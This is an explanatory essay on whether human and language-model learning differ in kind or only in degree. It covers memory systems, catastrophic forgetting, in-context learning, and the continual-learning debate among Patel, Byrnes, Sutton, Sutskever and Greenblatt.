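# Do human and machine reasoning differ in kind? Memory, learning and goal persistence in people and language models

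## Difference in kind, and how brains and language models learn

People get better at a job by doing it. They remember last month's mistakes, build on last month's ideas and pursue an aim for weeks. Language models, the computer programs behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained on a very large body of text to predict how text continues, and companies now use them for many of the same jobs people do. Researchers disagree about whether these programs can learn on the job as people do, and whether the difference is one of kind or only of degree. The answer matters for judging how far current AI is from general intelligence, which roughly means broad, flexible competence across many kinds of cognitive task, though researchers dispute the exact definition.

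Suppose a freight company hires a clerk to deal with customers whose shipments are missing, and gives a language model the same work. In the first week the model does much better, because it answers at once in any major language while the clerk has to ask where everything is. Six months later, the clerk knows that one depot mislabels pallets before public holidays, and can settle an unusual case by remembering a similar one from March. The model's weights, the adjustable numbers that hold what it learned in training, have not changed. The model may have improved too, but only through the notes, instructions and records that people or software have given it.

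People in the industry disagree about how much this matters. As Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* recounts, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in June 2025 that models lack continual learning (the ability to gain lasting knowledge and skills during use without losing earlier ones), and that this major bottleneck would not go away within a few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with him. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that August that there was some evidence the problem was easier than it looked, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues, August 2026), a survey of the field, still counted continual learning among the open problems and found that current systems store their memory largely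 outside the model.

### Three meanings of "in kind"

Whether the clerk and the model differ in kind depends on what the phrase means. It may mean that one system contains a process the other lacks. The clerk's brain gradually turns recent experience into lasting knowledge, while nothing in the model's ordinary operation changes its weights. This difference is easy to establish, but it may not affect what the two can do, because different mechanisms can do the same work. A filing cabinet works nothing like memory, yet a forgetful clerk with a good one may outperform a colleague who relies on memory alone.

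The claim may instead be about resources. Two systems then differ in degree if giving the weaker one more of what it already has (memory, data, computing power) would remove the difference, and in kind if no amount would. Experiments can help test this version by giving the weaker system more memory or data and measuring whether the gap keeps shrinking or levels off.

The strongest version of the claim is that one of the two systems cannot solve some class of problems at all. Establishing this takes a proof or, without one, a very long record of failure. This version doesn't follow from the claim about resources. A learner that always needs a thousand examples where another needs one will never close that gap by getting more examples, but it may still learn to do everything the other can.

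### A worked example: nested brackets

A small computer science problem about strings of brackets shows how one of these claims can be true while another is false. A string such as (()()) is well nested if every closing bracket pairs with an earlier opening one and none stays open at the end. Its depth is the largest number of brackets open at once, which is two in this example.

A finite-state machine reads the string one symbol at a time. After each symbol it is in one of a fixed number of states, and it has no other memory. To check strings nested up to three deep, it needs four states to record whether zero, one, two or three brackets are open, and a fifth for rejection. With two types of bracket, round and square, it must also track which type is open at each level, so checking to depth D takes 2^(D+1) − 1 states besides the rejecting one, or 15 for depth three and 2,047 for depth ten.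 The number of states grows fast, but a large enough machine exists for any fixed depth.

No finite-state machine can check bracket nesting at every depth. Suppose a machine with N states separately reads N + 1 strings, made of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to N opening brackets. There are more strings than states, so two of the strings, with i and j brackets, must leave the machine in the same state. If i closing brackets are then added to each, the machine must accept both or reject both, even though only the string that began with i opening brackets is well nested.

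(Where a line of this sort falls depends on the device. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) describes a logic with just two operators for referring to the past, which can define the well-nested strings of depth one and already fails at depth two.)

Adding a stack, a pile that can be reached only from the top, removes the limit. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021) gives a procedure in which the machine puts each opening bracket on the stack and, at each closing bracket, takes the top one off and checks that the two are of the same type. The height of the stack is the current depth, so strings of depth D or less need a stack with only D places. Deeper strings need a taller stack but no new rules, whereas the finite-state machine needs new states and new rules for each further level. Every physical computer has finite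 memory and is therefore, strictly speaking, a finite-state machine, so the difference in kind holds only between idealised machines, and real ones differ in what an engineer has to add to go one level deeper.

Human language has the same nested structure. English grammar lets one clause interrupt another, and a third interrupt the second, with no stated limit. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) uses this centre-embedding to argue that no finite-state machine can capture the grammar. It also repeats the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence (what the grammar allows) and performance (what speakers manage), and notes that people rarely meet nesting deeper than three levels.

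People are rather poor at understanding centre-embedded sentences. "The patient the nurse the clinic had hired admitted met Jack" is grammatical: the clinic had hired the nurse, the nurse admitted the patient, and the patient met Jack. Without "admitted" the sentence is ungrammatical, yet readers tend to find that version easier and often don't notice that a verb is missing. In *An interference account of the missing-VP effect*, Häussler and Bader (2015) say that three or more levels of centre-embedding exceed human capacity. Drawing on experiments in German, they argue that readers miss the error because two unfinished clauses both need a verb and the reader attaches the verb to the wrong one, not simply because readers run out of memory.

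People also have trouble with nested sequences that aren't sentences. Ferrigno, Cheyette and Carey (2025), in *Do Humans Use Push‐Down Stacks When Learning or Producing Center‐Embedded Sequences?*, had 50 adults learn to click blue shapes and then the matching red shapes in reverse order. On new shapes, with no feedback, participants got 79% of sequences right with two nested pairs and 44% with three. After 40 practice trials with feedback on three pairs, they got 55% right with four. By comparison, a finite-state machine with 31 working states would check two types of bracket nested to depth four without error. Participants' pauses between clicks shortened steadily through the second half of each sequence. This fits repeatedly searching a remembered list from the front, whereas a stack would give even pauses. The shapes were abstract, so the result does not show how people parse sentences.

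In theory, a person who grasps the rule "close them in reverse order" differs in kind from a finite-state machine, but in practice the person does worse than a modest one. Writing things down extends the person's limit by adding memory, while the rule stays the same.

Something similar happens with language models. Nearly all of them are transformers, a network design that passes each token (a word or piece of a word) through a fixed number of layers, which limits the computation available in a single pass. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained small four-layer transformers on a task with nested brackets. The networks solved the task at every input size up to 256 when nesting depth was capped at four, but only up to 64 without the cap. When the researchers trained on inputs of size 32 or less and tested on longer ones, only one training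 run, on one of 27 network configurations, solved the uncapped task with one type of bracket up to size 256, which shows that a workable solution existed but training hardly ever found it.

Large commercial models did no better in one pass. Altabaa and colleagues gave five of them three solved examples each with reasoning switched off, and none solved the bracket tasks at size 128. In theory, a transformer can simulate any computation if it writes out intermediate results, reads them back in and has enough steps. With reasoning on, GPT-5, by then a year old, solved most of the other tasks through size 128 but still failed on brackets. The researchers suspect that their answer format caused this failure, because it required the set of permitted next symbols at every position. They also found that small transformers could not fit even their training examples on a different task, deciding whether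 a string holds an odd number of ones. That result points to a difficulty in learning rather than a limit on what the design can represent, so persistent failure on a task is weak evidence that the design cannot do it.

### How a language model takes in information

Training begins with random weights. The developer's software shows the network a stretch of text, has it predict the next token, measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. After an enormous number of these steps, further rounds of training follow, some of them based on human ratings of the model's answers. Once the developer releases the model, its weights stay fixed, so praising or correcting it in a chat does not change them. *Transformer* notes that this is an advantage, because hostile users could otherwise teach a public model almost anything.

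The context window, the text that a model can take into account at one time, does change from moment to moment. It holds instructions, conversation, documents and the model's own earlier output. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, no longer a new model, had room for about two million tokens, or some 25 novels. A job can produce more text than that. If the freight clerk handles 60 cases a day at 500 words each, six months of work comes to nearly four million words, or roughly five million tokens.

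A model can improve at a task using text in its context window, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, and OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated it in 2020. A model shown three customer letters with the replies the company prefers will answer a fourth letter in a similar way. Part of the mechanism is a set of small circuits in transformers called induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. The fixed weights supply a general procedure for using examples but don't store the examples in the window, so the improvement is lost once that text leaves the window.

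Developers work around this with external notes. Software saves facts from a session in a database and later copies the relevant ones into the window. A chatbot's apparent memory of its user usually works this way. Transformer compares the arrangement to the man in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memory from both a search tool and a long window, because memory also requires deciding what to keep, when to update it, how to resolve conflicts and what to delete.

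Those decisions are made partly by the harness, the software around a model that controls its input, its memory and what it can do between steps. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), defines a working agent as a language model plus a harness. The harness assembles the prompt, calls outside tools, records the state of the task and runs the model again, in a loop, until the task is complete. It is therefore fairer to compare the clerk, who has a desk, files and colleagues, with a model and its harness than with a model alone. The score of the combined system may depend as much on the harness as on the model's weights.

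### How a person remembers

Psychologists divide human memory into several systems, though the boundaries between them are blurry. Working memory holds whatever a person is thinking about now. Finley (2025), in *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*, says it lasts 15 to 20 seconds without rehearsal and holds about four chunks (the older figure was seven). A chunk is any unit that already has meaning for the person. According to work reviewed in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, people recall about three chunks when experimenters prevent silent rehearsal. This is tiny compared with a context window of two million tokens, though a chunk can be a whole familiar procedure and a token is often less than a word.

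Long-term memory can hold a lifetime's experience without reaching any known limit. Episodic memory stores events with their time and place, such as the odd case in March. Semantic memory stores facts, such as the depot's habit with pallets. Procedural memory stores skills, such as the clerk's ability, after six months, to use the booking screen without thinking about each step. Finley adds external memory, meaning paper, computers and other people, which includes the notebook where the clerk has recorded much of what they have learned.

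The best-known evidence for separate systems comes from the patient H.M., who lost the ability to form new lasting memories of events after surgeons removed parts of both his temporal lobes to treat epilepsy. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star while he watched his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, though he never remembered having seen the task before. The usual conclusion is that skill and knowledge depend on separate systems. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* argues that H.M. received and used spoken instructions every time, so his case does not show skill working without knowledge.

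Damage like H.M.'s also disrupts recent memories while leaving remote ones intact. This suggests that memories move as they age. In this process, which neuroscientists call consolidation, a recent experience becomes lasting knowledge as it passes from the hippocampus, a small structure deep in the temporal lobe, to the neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet. The leading explanation for why the brain stores things twice came from the failures of artificial networks.

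### Catastrophic forgetting and the two-system brain

When people learn something that conflicts with what they already know, the old knowledge fades, but in a simple neural network it can vanish, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, compares two experiments. In one, people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, then learned new adjectives for the same syllables, and they forgot the first set fairly gradually. In the other, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a network the 17 addition facts that involve a one (1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and 1 + 2 to 1 + 9). When they then taught it the twos, its performance on the ones collapsed.

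Training a network on a new task can make it worse at an old one because both tasks use the same weights. A network with weights w has error O(w) on the old task and N(w) on the new one. Each training step on the new task changes the weights by −η∇N, where η is a small step size and ∇N points in the direction in which the new error rises fastest. This changes the old error by approximately −η(∇O · ∇N). If the two tasks pull the weights in opposite directions, ∇O · ∇N is negative and the old error goes up. Training doesn't correct this increase because it no longer includes the old examples.

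Giving each task its own weights could prevent forgetting, but knowledge of one case helps with another because they share weights. French observes that the features that let networks generalize and cope with damaged input are also the root cause of the forgetting. Mixing old examples in with the new keeps the benefit of shared weights while training reduces both errors together. In a simulation in *Sleep prevents catastrophic forgetting in spiking neural networks*, training on a second task dropped the network's score on the first to 0.52, no better than chance, and interleaving the two tasks prevented the loss. However, interleaving is slow. *A complementary systems account of word learning* stresses that such a network takes in a new item only over many presentations. This is too slow for an animal that has to learn from a single encounter with a predator.

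In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) proposed that the brain avoids the dilemma by dividing learning between the hippocampus and the neocortex. The hippocampus records each event immediately, using distinct patterns of activity even for similar events so that new memories do not overwrite old ones. Later, including during sleep, it reactivates those patterns in the neocortex, and each reactivation slightly changes the connections there. Because the neocortex learns new events gradually, mixed with older material, it can extract what they have in common without losing what it had already learned.

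Brain scans of adults who had learned new words fit this picture. In *Direct neural evidence for the contrastive roles of the complementary learning systems*, people who named the new items faster relied more on the regions that serve established vocabulary and less on those for episodic memory. Hippocampal activity during naming predicted more than half of the variation in how much participants retained six months later. These findings are correlational, so they cannot show that replay caused the shift.

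The original theory also doesn't explain why some memories seem to depend on the hippocampus permanently. Sun, Advani and colleagues (2023), in *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems*, built a mathematical model in which a fast "notebook" records experiences and replays them to a slow "student". When the simulated world was fully predictable, more replay always helped the student deal with new situations. When it was noisy, replay past a certain point made the student worse, because it began to learn chance details of particular days. When it was very noisy, any replay did harm. They propose that the brain consolidates a memory only as far as this improves generalization. On this view, the clerk is better off remembering the March case as one strange episode than turning it into a rule about freight. The theory, which was tested on simulated networks, suggests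 that forgetting details may be less of a defect in people than it seems.

A language model's weights resemble the slow student. *Transformer* holds that models have nothing to do the job of the hippocampus. This is slightly too strong, because a context window and a file of notes both record new events at once without overwriting anything in the weights. But in ordinary use, no process replays last week's cases from these records into the weights among older material, though researchers are testing methods that update weights during use. Han and colleagues caution that such borrowed terms are a vocabulary for design, not evidence that the two kinds of memory are equivalent. Still, the clerk and the model plainly differ in mechanism. Whether they differ in resources is an open question. A context window three times the size of Gemini 1.5 Pro's would hold every case the clerk handled in six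 months, but it would take an experiment to find out whether a model with all of them in view handles the next case as well as the clerk does.

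## The case that human learning is different in kind

Patel's objection to language models came from trying to use them for work on his podcast. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (June 2025), he estimated that he had spent over a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help draft essays. These jobs take text in and put text out, which should suit a language model, but he scored the results at five out of ten. The lack of improvement bothered him more than the score itself. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and thinking hard about what his audience liked, but he could find no way to give a model general feedback that would last.

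Patel thinks people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and find small efficiencies as they practise, and less because of their raw intelligence. He compares prompting a model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. When the first student makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. When he fails, the teacher improves the notes for a third student. Patel thinks no child would learn to play this way, however good the notes became.

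Models do improve within a session. When Patel co-wrote essays with one, its first few paragraphs were bad. He rewrote them and showed it his versions, and it began to make good suggestions. It lost this progress when the session ended. Some tools are meant to preserve such progress through compaction, which replaces a long session history with a summary so that work can continue. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, often reversed an improvement they had made earlier because the summary left out the reason for it.

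The saxophone comparison is a little unfair because each new student in the story is a beginner, while a model starts every session with the same very broad training. The model is more like an experienced musician with notes about an unfamiliar band. Playing an instrument is also a motor skill, which is hard to convey in words, while the freight clerk's discovery about the depot and its pallets fits on one line. But much of what an editor learns about taste probably can't be written down so easily. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* likens the loss at the end of a session to anterograde amnesia, the condition of the patient H.M., who improved at a skill without remembering his lessons. A model with good notes is in the opposite position, since it has a record of every lesson but practice has not changed its weights.

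### Byrnes's argument about imitation

Patel describes a shortfall, but he doesn't rule out that a longer context window or better notes could fix it. In 2026 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws heavily on neuroscience, argued that they couldn't.

Byrnes thinks the hard part of continual learning is building new knowledge, including new concepts, and that people who hope to solve it with longer context windows mistake it for a problem of losing track of information. He imagines giving a man from 30,000 BC a database of a thousand textbooks and asking him to design a cheaper laser rangefinder. The database might contain the safe energy limit for a laser pulse of a given length, but the man doesn't know what a laser, a pulse or a nanosecond is. He would need years of study before he could use the database. Byrnes likewise says that no system of notes would let a 15-year-old do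 the work of the 35-year-old expert she might become.

Byrnes's argument begins with how people learn. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* summarises his picture of the brain as two interacting systems. One learns from experience during life, rather like a neural network that starts with random weights. The other is mostly hardwired and supplies the goals and rewards that shape the learning. This puts the brain in the same broad family as reinforcement learning programs, which try actions and adjust their weights to earn more reward. Byrnes's examples are the deep Q network, which learned to play Atari games in 2013, and AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. Both have one rule for choosing the next action and another for permanently changing the weights. Both can go from nothing to expert level without an expert to copy, and each thing they learn can build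 on the last.

Suppose researchers record a deep Q network as it learns the game Breakout over a million steps, and train a transformer to predict the network's next move at every point in the record. They then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. Byrnes expects it to copy the kind of play in the record, but not to keep improving for another ten million moves until it plays far better than anything it was trained on, as the original network might.

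His reason concerns each learner's hypothesis space, the set of explanations it can consider. He compares the transformer with Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every possible computer program. Solomonoff induction gives each n-bit program a starting weight of 2^(−n), discards programs that contradict the data, and predicts by a weighted vote of the rest. The deep Q network, including its rule for changing its own network weights, is a program, so it is in this set, and with enough data the method's predictions converge on its behaviour. But the method needs unlimited computing power. Training a transformer searches a much smaller set, containing only what a transformer can compute with fixed weights, so it converges on whichever member comes closest to the deep Q network.

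Byrnes considers it hopeless in practice for a transformer to closely imitate a long learning process. The program being imitated changed its weights at each of a million steps, and later changes depended on earlier ones. The transformer has to reproduce the effect using only its activations, the temporary numbers it computes as it reads. Byrnes argues that the only practical way to find out where millions of updates lead is to carry them out, which means running the learning algorithm itself rather than imitating it. So a model may be able to imitate a man called Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of studying category theory, but not the process that took him from one to the other. At least, Byrnes thinks it couldn't imitate that process in a way that would extend to Joe spending years on a field that nobody has written about.

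Byrnes illustrates the difference with Amodei's phrase, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". If human geniuses were sealed in such a place for the equivalent of 100 years, with a virtual world to live in and no outside contact, they would develop new sciences and new schools of philosophy. Byrnes believes that language models with fixed weights would produce nothing of the kind, however long their context windows, because they couldn't even understand, criticise and build on a textbook about a science unlike anything in their training data. One reader objected that people need data too, and that babies sealed in the same building wouldn't even learn to speak. That is true, but Byrnes's geniuses and the models would both start with an education. He also allows that future models might match what the geniuses could do in one minute, since people can't build many new concepts in a minute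 either.

### Sutton, Javed and Sutskever

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks that imitation is the wrong place to start. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), he said that language models learn what a person would say, not what will happen. Learning during ordinary life requires a signal that shows whether an action was right. A reinforcement learner gets this signal from its reward, but a language model in conversation gets none, and an unexpected reply from the user does not change the model. Infants wave their hands and move their eyes with nobody to copy, and squirrels learn about the world without schooling. Sutton believes that understanding a squirrel would take researchers almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

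Patel replied that people imitate a great deal. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that no one could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare the meat safely, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed, but said imitation is a small addition to trial and error. Patel also noted that a model had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which suggests that developers can give models goals. Sutton answered that mathematics is more like planning, because the consequences of a step can be computed, whereas the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned. In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel described imitation as reinforcement learning with episodes one token long, and said it could obviously help models learn from ground truth. This seems right about training, since developers can begin with imitation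 and then reward correct answers. Sutton's complaint about missing feedback therefore applies better to a model already in use.

Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* sets out what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. Any agent's picture of the world is therefore an approximation that needs constant updating. If this is correct, a larger frozen model starts with a better approximation but still falls behind, and no amount of prior training removes the need to keep learning. This is a claim of a difference in kind in the resource sense. It doesn't settle whether a frozen model could keep up by updating its notes, a question that Byrnes's point about concepts bears on.

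Neither man thinks the difference applies to all machines. Sutton says language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence and that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" using ideas from their algorithm, continual backprop. The two aim to build a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts. Patel and Byrnes also expect machines to learn continually one day, so all of them are contrasting systems that keep changing their weights with systems that have stopped.

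In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He described two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and becomes one of the best in the world, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models resemble the first, only more so. He also said that a 15-year-old, who has seen a tiny fraction of a model's training data, knows much less than the model but knows it more deeply, and wouldn't make some of the mistakes that models make. His example was a model that fixes a bug by introducing a second one, then fixes the second by bringing back the first.

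Sutskever doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform this. That is again a claim about resources, but he offered it as a judgment, without measurements. Part of the gap may have an ordinary cause. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before anyone grades the result, and it learns nothing until then. A value function provides a running estimate of how well things are going, much as a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. Sutskever suspects that emotions give people a value function. He mentioned a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and stayed articulate and good at puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks. Sutskever also said, however, that a model can learn anything without a value function that it can learn with one, only more slowly, so he attributed the basic difference to generalization.

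In a passage quoted in Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025), Sutskever says that a human being is not an artificial general intelligence (AGI), because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead. He adds that even a superintelligent 15-year-old would know very little and would have to learn a job.

### How much learning fits inside fixed weights

Byrnes's argument depends on how much a network can learn without changing its weights, and it can certainly learn something. Suppose a model's context window contains two examples of an unknown rule y = Wx, in which an input of 1 gives 2 and an input of 2 gives 4. A conventional learner could start with W = 0 and take one step of gradient descent, the usual training method. With a step size of 0.4, this gives W = (0.4/2) × (2×1 + 4×2) = 2, so the learner predicts 6 for an input of 3.

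An attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in the text, can get the same answer without storing a new W. It multiplies each example's output by that example's input and by the new input, then adds the results and scales the sum: (0.4/2) × (2×1×3 + 4×2×3) = 6. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proved that a simplified attention layer can carry out one such gradient step on any problem of this type. They then trained a single layer on randomly generated problems with ten examples each, without specifying a method for solving them. Its predictions matched those of one gradient step almost exactly, even when the researchers changed the range of the inputs. Several layers in a row did better than the same number of plain gradient steps because the network had also learned to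 transform the inputs.

Fixed weights can therefore hold a procedure for learning as well as the results of past learning. The experiments used small transformers and simple regression problems, and von Oswald and colleagues expect their account to explain only part of what happens in larger models. The small number of learning steps also supports Byrnes's argument. If each layer provides about one step, a network with a hundred layers takes about a hundred steps per token, while a deep Q network takes millions. Byrnes himself cites the paper as evidence of what models might do in the geniuses' one minute.

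Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, made a more ambitious claim, and their experiment is close to the one Byrnes imagines. They ran a reinforcement learning program on many tasks and saved the whole history of each run, from clumsy early attempts to competent play. They trained a transformer to predict the next action in these histories, froze its weights and gave it new tasks. In one environment, Dark Room, an agent moves around a 9-by-9 grid, has 20 steps to find a goal it cannot see, and is rewarded only for reaching it. The frozen transformer got better from one attempt to the next, and needed less experience than the program it had learned from. It improved only when its context window was long enough to cover several attempts. A transformer trained only on expert play mostly failed to improve.

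This result is weak evidence against Byrnes because the network could have succeeded without a general method of learning. The tasks in Dark Room differ only in the location of the goal, so the network can wander until its window contains a successful attempt, then return to where that attempt ended. The expert-trained network may have failed because its training data contained only successful attempts, and so no examples of changing course after a failure. Another test, by Laskin and colleagues, is stronger evidence. They trained a transformer on a game with ten levers in which the rewards were nearly always under odd-numbered levers. When they moved the rewards to the even-numbered levers, the transformer did nearly as well as the algorithm it had imitated. However, the problem was small, with only ten levers and a hundred pulls.

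Byrnes calls the paper misleading. He says that work of this kind fails to separate learning how to play from a teacher and learning how to learn from one. To tell them apart, he proposes cutting off the training records well before the teacher has finished improving, then checking whether the imitator goes on to discover better strategies than any in the records. He had found no paper that showed this. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* (2025) reports that such models inherit the faults of the algorithms they imitate, mainly because those algorithms improve gradually. This suggests that the models copy part of the learning process, though that falls short of surpassing the teacher. Laskin and colleagues named long tasks as their method's main limitation, since several attempts have to fit in the context window at once.

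Computers can also search for a learning algorithm. Byrnes thinks this takes too much computation for anything beyond adjusting a few settings, and says that even ambitious searches cover a space of only about 100 bits. Lehman (2025), in *AI that develops its own algorithms*, describes a system that seems to have done better. One network set the learning rule for a population of game-playing agents, and the agents' results were used to improve that network repeatedly. The resulting rule matched or beat the best existing ones, including on some tasks it had never encountered. So Byrnes may be too pessimistic about search. But the agents that use such a rule still learn in the ordinary way, by changing their own weights, so the result doesn't support the idea that a frozen network can do without weight changes.

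### Notes, reasoning and the missing linear algebra

A model doesn't have to do all its learning in one pass, because it can write down what it has worked out and read it back. Byrnes replies with another thought experiment, in which a developer removes every trace of linear algebra from a model's training data and then puts several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that the books don't address or develop the subject further.

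Byrnes's argument depends on how transformers pass information between layers. When a transformer processes a token, each layer can use what the layers below it computed about earlier tokens, but nothing from the layers above. The lower layers can use the top layers' results only if the model writes them out as text. The concepts in linear algebra depend on one another, and nobody can understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrix multiplication. For each new token, Byrnes says, the model has to make sense of all these concepts again within a limited number of layers, and its own notes are just more text to make sense of, like the textbook. A human student's notes help because her brain has changed by the time she rereads them. They wouldn't help her much if she could read them before the course began.

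Others in the discussion replied that a model could learn to write notes that suit it. If it wrote a good explanation of what a matrix is, its lower layers might represent the idea quickly from then on. The model also keeps the activations it computed while reading that explanation and uses them for every later token, so they serve some of the same function as changed weights. Byrnes answered that textbooks already contain good explanations. The others thought that with enough training a model might find explanations that suited it better, even if the process was messy and very inefficient. They added that the human development of linear algebra was also messy and inefficient.

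Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes proposed it, so both sides were arguing from intuition. They agree that, in theory, a transformer that writes and rereads without limit could simulate any learning algorithm. Byrnes considers this irrelevant, since a model could run such a simulation without understanding anything, and doing so would take an absurd amount of computing. He claims that no realistic amount of text and computing would be enough, not that some problems are impossible for fixed-weight models, so his claim has to be tested by measurement. He is wrong if performance on truly new material keeps rising as models get more room for notes and reasoning, and probably right if it levels off well below what people manage.

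Truly new material is hard to find. One reader pointed out that, ten years ago, the same argument would have seemed to rule out models doing programming tasks that take experts eight hours and require learning something about an unfamiliar codebase. Byrnes replied that this shouldn't count as learning, because a person who had read two billion lines of code, which would take about 100 years of reading day and night, could do those tasks by recombining what she already knew. He may be right, but if every success can count as recombination, hardly any result could count against him. Tests on invented games are fairer because the rules appear nowhere in the training data.

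### Reinforcement learning and training during use

Developers no longer train models by imitation alone. After a model has learned to predict text, they have it attempt problems in mathematics, programming and other fields, and strengthen whatever led to correct answers. Readers raised this with Byrnes, who admitted that he had been sloppy in moving between several claims. He still thinks that imitation supplies most of what language models can do, though he doesn't feel strongly about it. More broadly, he thinks that no form of training can teach a frozen network to do the work of large-scale continual learning. His reasoning about millions of updates applies here too, because the weights stop changing on release whatever training method the developer used.

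Reinforcement learning, however, can target learning itself. Human writing rarely records how its authors' brains changed, so a model that imitates it gets little direct instruction in learning. One proposal is to have a model do a task, write notes, and do a second task with those notes, then reward it for its success on both. Longer tasks should also help, since a model that has to work for days before it gets a reward does better if it can learn along the way. How far this goes is an empirical question that Byrnes's comparison of hypothesis spaces can't settle. The comparison shows only that the frozen network will not be identical to the learner, not that it will be a poor substitute.

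A simpler answer to Byrnes is to let the weights change. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* argues that a whole system can learn continually even if the model inside it does not. In a sense this happens already. As the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains, a company may collect feedback on one version of a model, then train and release a new one. Someone who knew ChatGPT only as a single product, not as separate versions, might well conclude that it learns from its mistakes. But it learns only at each release, and mostly about what users have in common, so it would probably never learn about the freight company's depot. A co-writer of AI 2027, a scenario about rapid AI progress, suggested in reply to Patel that developers could run extra training every week, and eventually every day, using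 data from the job. Researchers are also testing faster ways to update weights, such as Doc-to-LoRA and Nested Learning.

Byrnes's argument doesn't rule any of this out. He tells readers not to conclude that language models are dumb or that they can't scale to superintelligence, and he leaves open whether someone could build a continual learning system around one. If that worked, he says, the learning would come from the code that gathers data and updates the weights, not from imitation. He expects somebody to invent real continual learning in that form sooner or later. He doubts that a closed group of language models could invent useful concepts and train them into their own weights, but he doesn't argue for this belief. His argument does support a difference in kind between a learner and a frozen copy of one, though developers can choose not to freeze the copy.

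In his reply to Patel, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt discusses whether such a loop would learn as people do. Patel had considered a model that makes up practice problems for itself after getting feedback, and thought it sounded really hard to build. Greenblatt thinks that people learn on the job much as a reinforcement learner does. They notice that something went well or badly, because a colleague tells them or they see it themselves, and their brains update accordingly. He thinks current models judge their own work less reliably than people do, especially once training rewards them for a favourable verdict, and learn less from each attempt (lower sample efficiency). He calls these "more like quantitative than qualitative issues" and says that models are improving at both. He also thinks that some additional training would fix Patel's podcast tools, and that companies haven't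 made this easy to do.

But researchers can't always close a gap they can measure by adding more of the same resource, and giving a model more corrections doesn't make it learn more from each one. For that, developers need a better learning method, or evidence that larger models learn more from each correction. So Greenblatt and Sutskever may be describing the same shortfall, but they disagree about whether steady improvement of present methods will remove it. Neither gives figures that would settle this.

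Greenblatt estimates that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10^23 operations over a lifetime, and he expects training runs to reach 10^27 soon, over three thousand times as many. He calculates that if a model could learn as much from each experience as the best human learners, with about the same amount of computing, a run of that size would produce a vastly superhuman system almost at once. He concludes that models must either keep learning less from each example or use more computing on it than a brain does. He still expects them to reach a very high level of ability, partly because a developer can train a model once on far more data than any person could take in and then use the result everywhere.

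## The case that the difference is one of degree

Greenblatt's estimate leaves room for a model that learns inefficiently and still becomes very able. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a February commentary in the journal Nature, care mainly about the ability. The four authors, who between them cover philosophy, linguistics and computer science, conclude that current language models already have general intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes much of their reasoning, which comes to this:

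1. People credit one another with general intelligence because of how they behave, talk and solve problems, without looking inside anyone's head.
2. No single test is decisive, but evidence accumulates.
3. Current models supply more of this evidence than people demand of any individual.
4. So people should draw the same conclusion about current models.

Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes how they sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, the next is expert work such as gold-medal results at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. In February 2026 they judged that the best models had reached the expert tier. They don't require the highest tier because hardly any human reaches it. Earlier, in March 2025, judges in a Turing test, who chat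 by text and guess who is human, took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a person 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual people.

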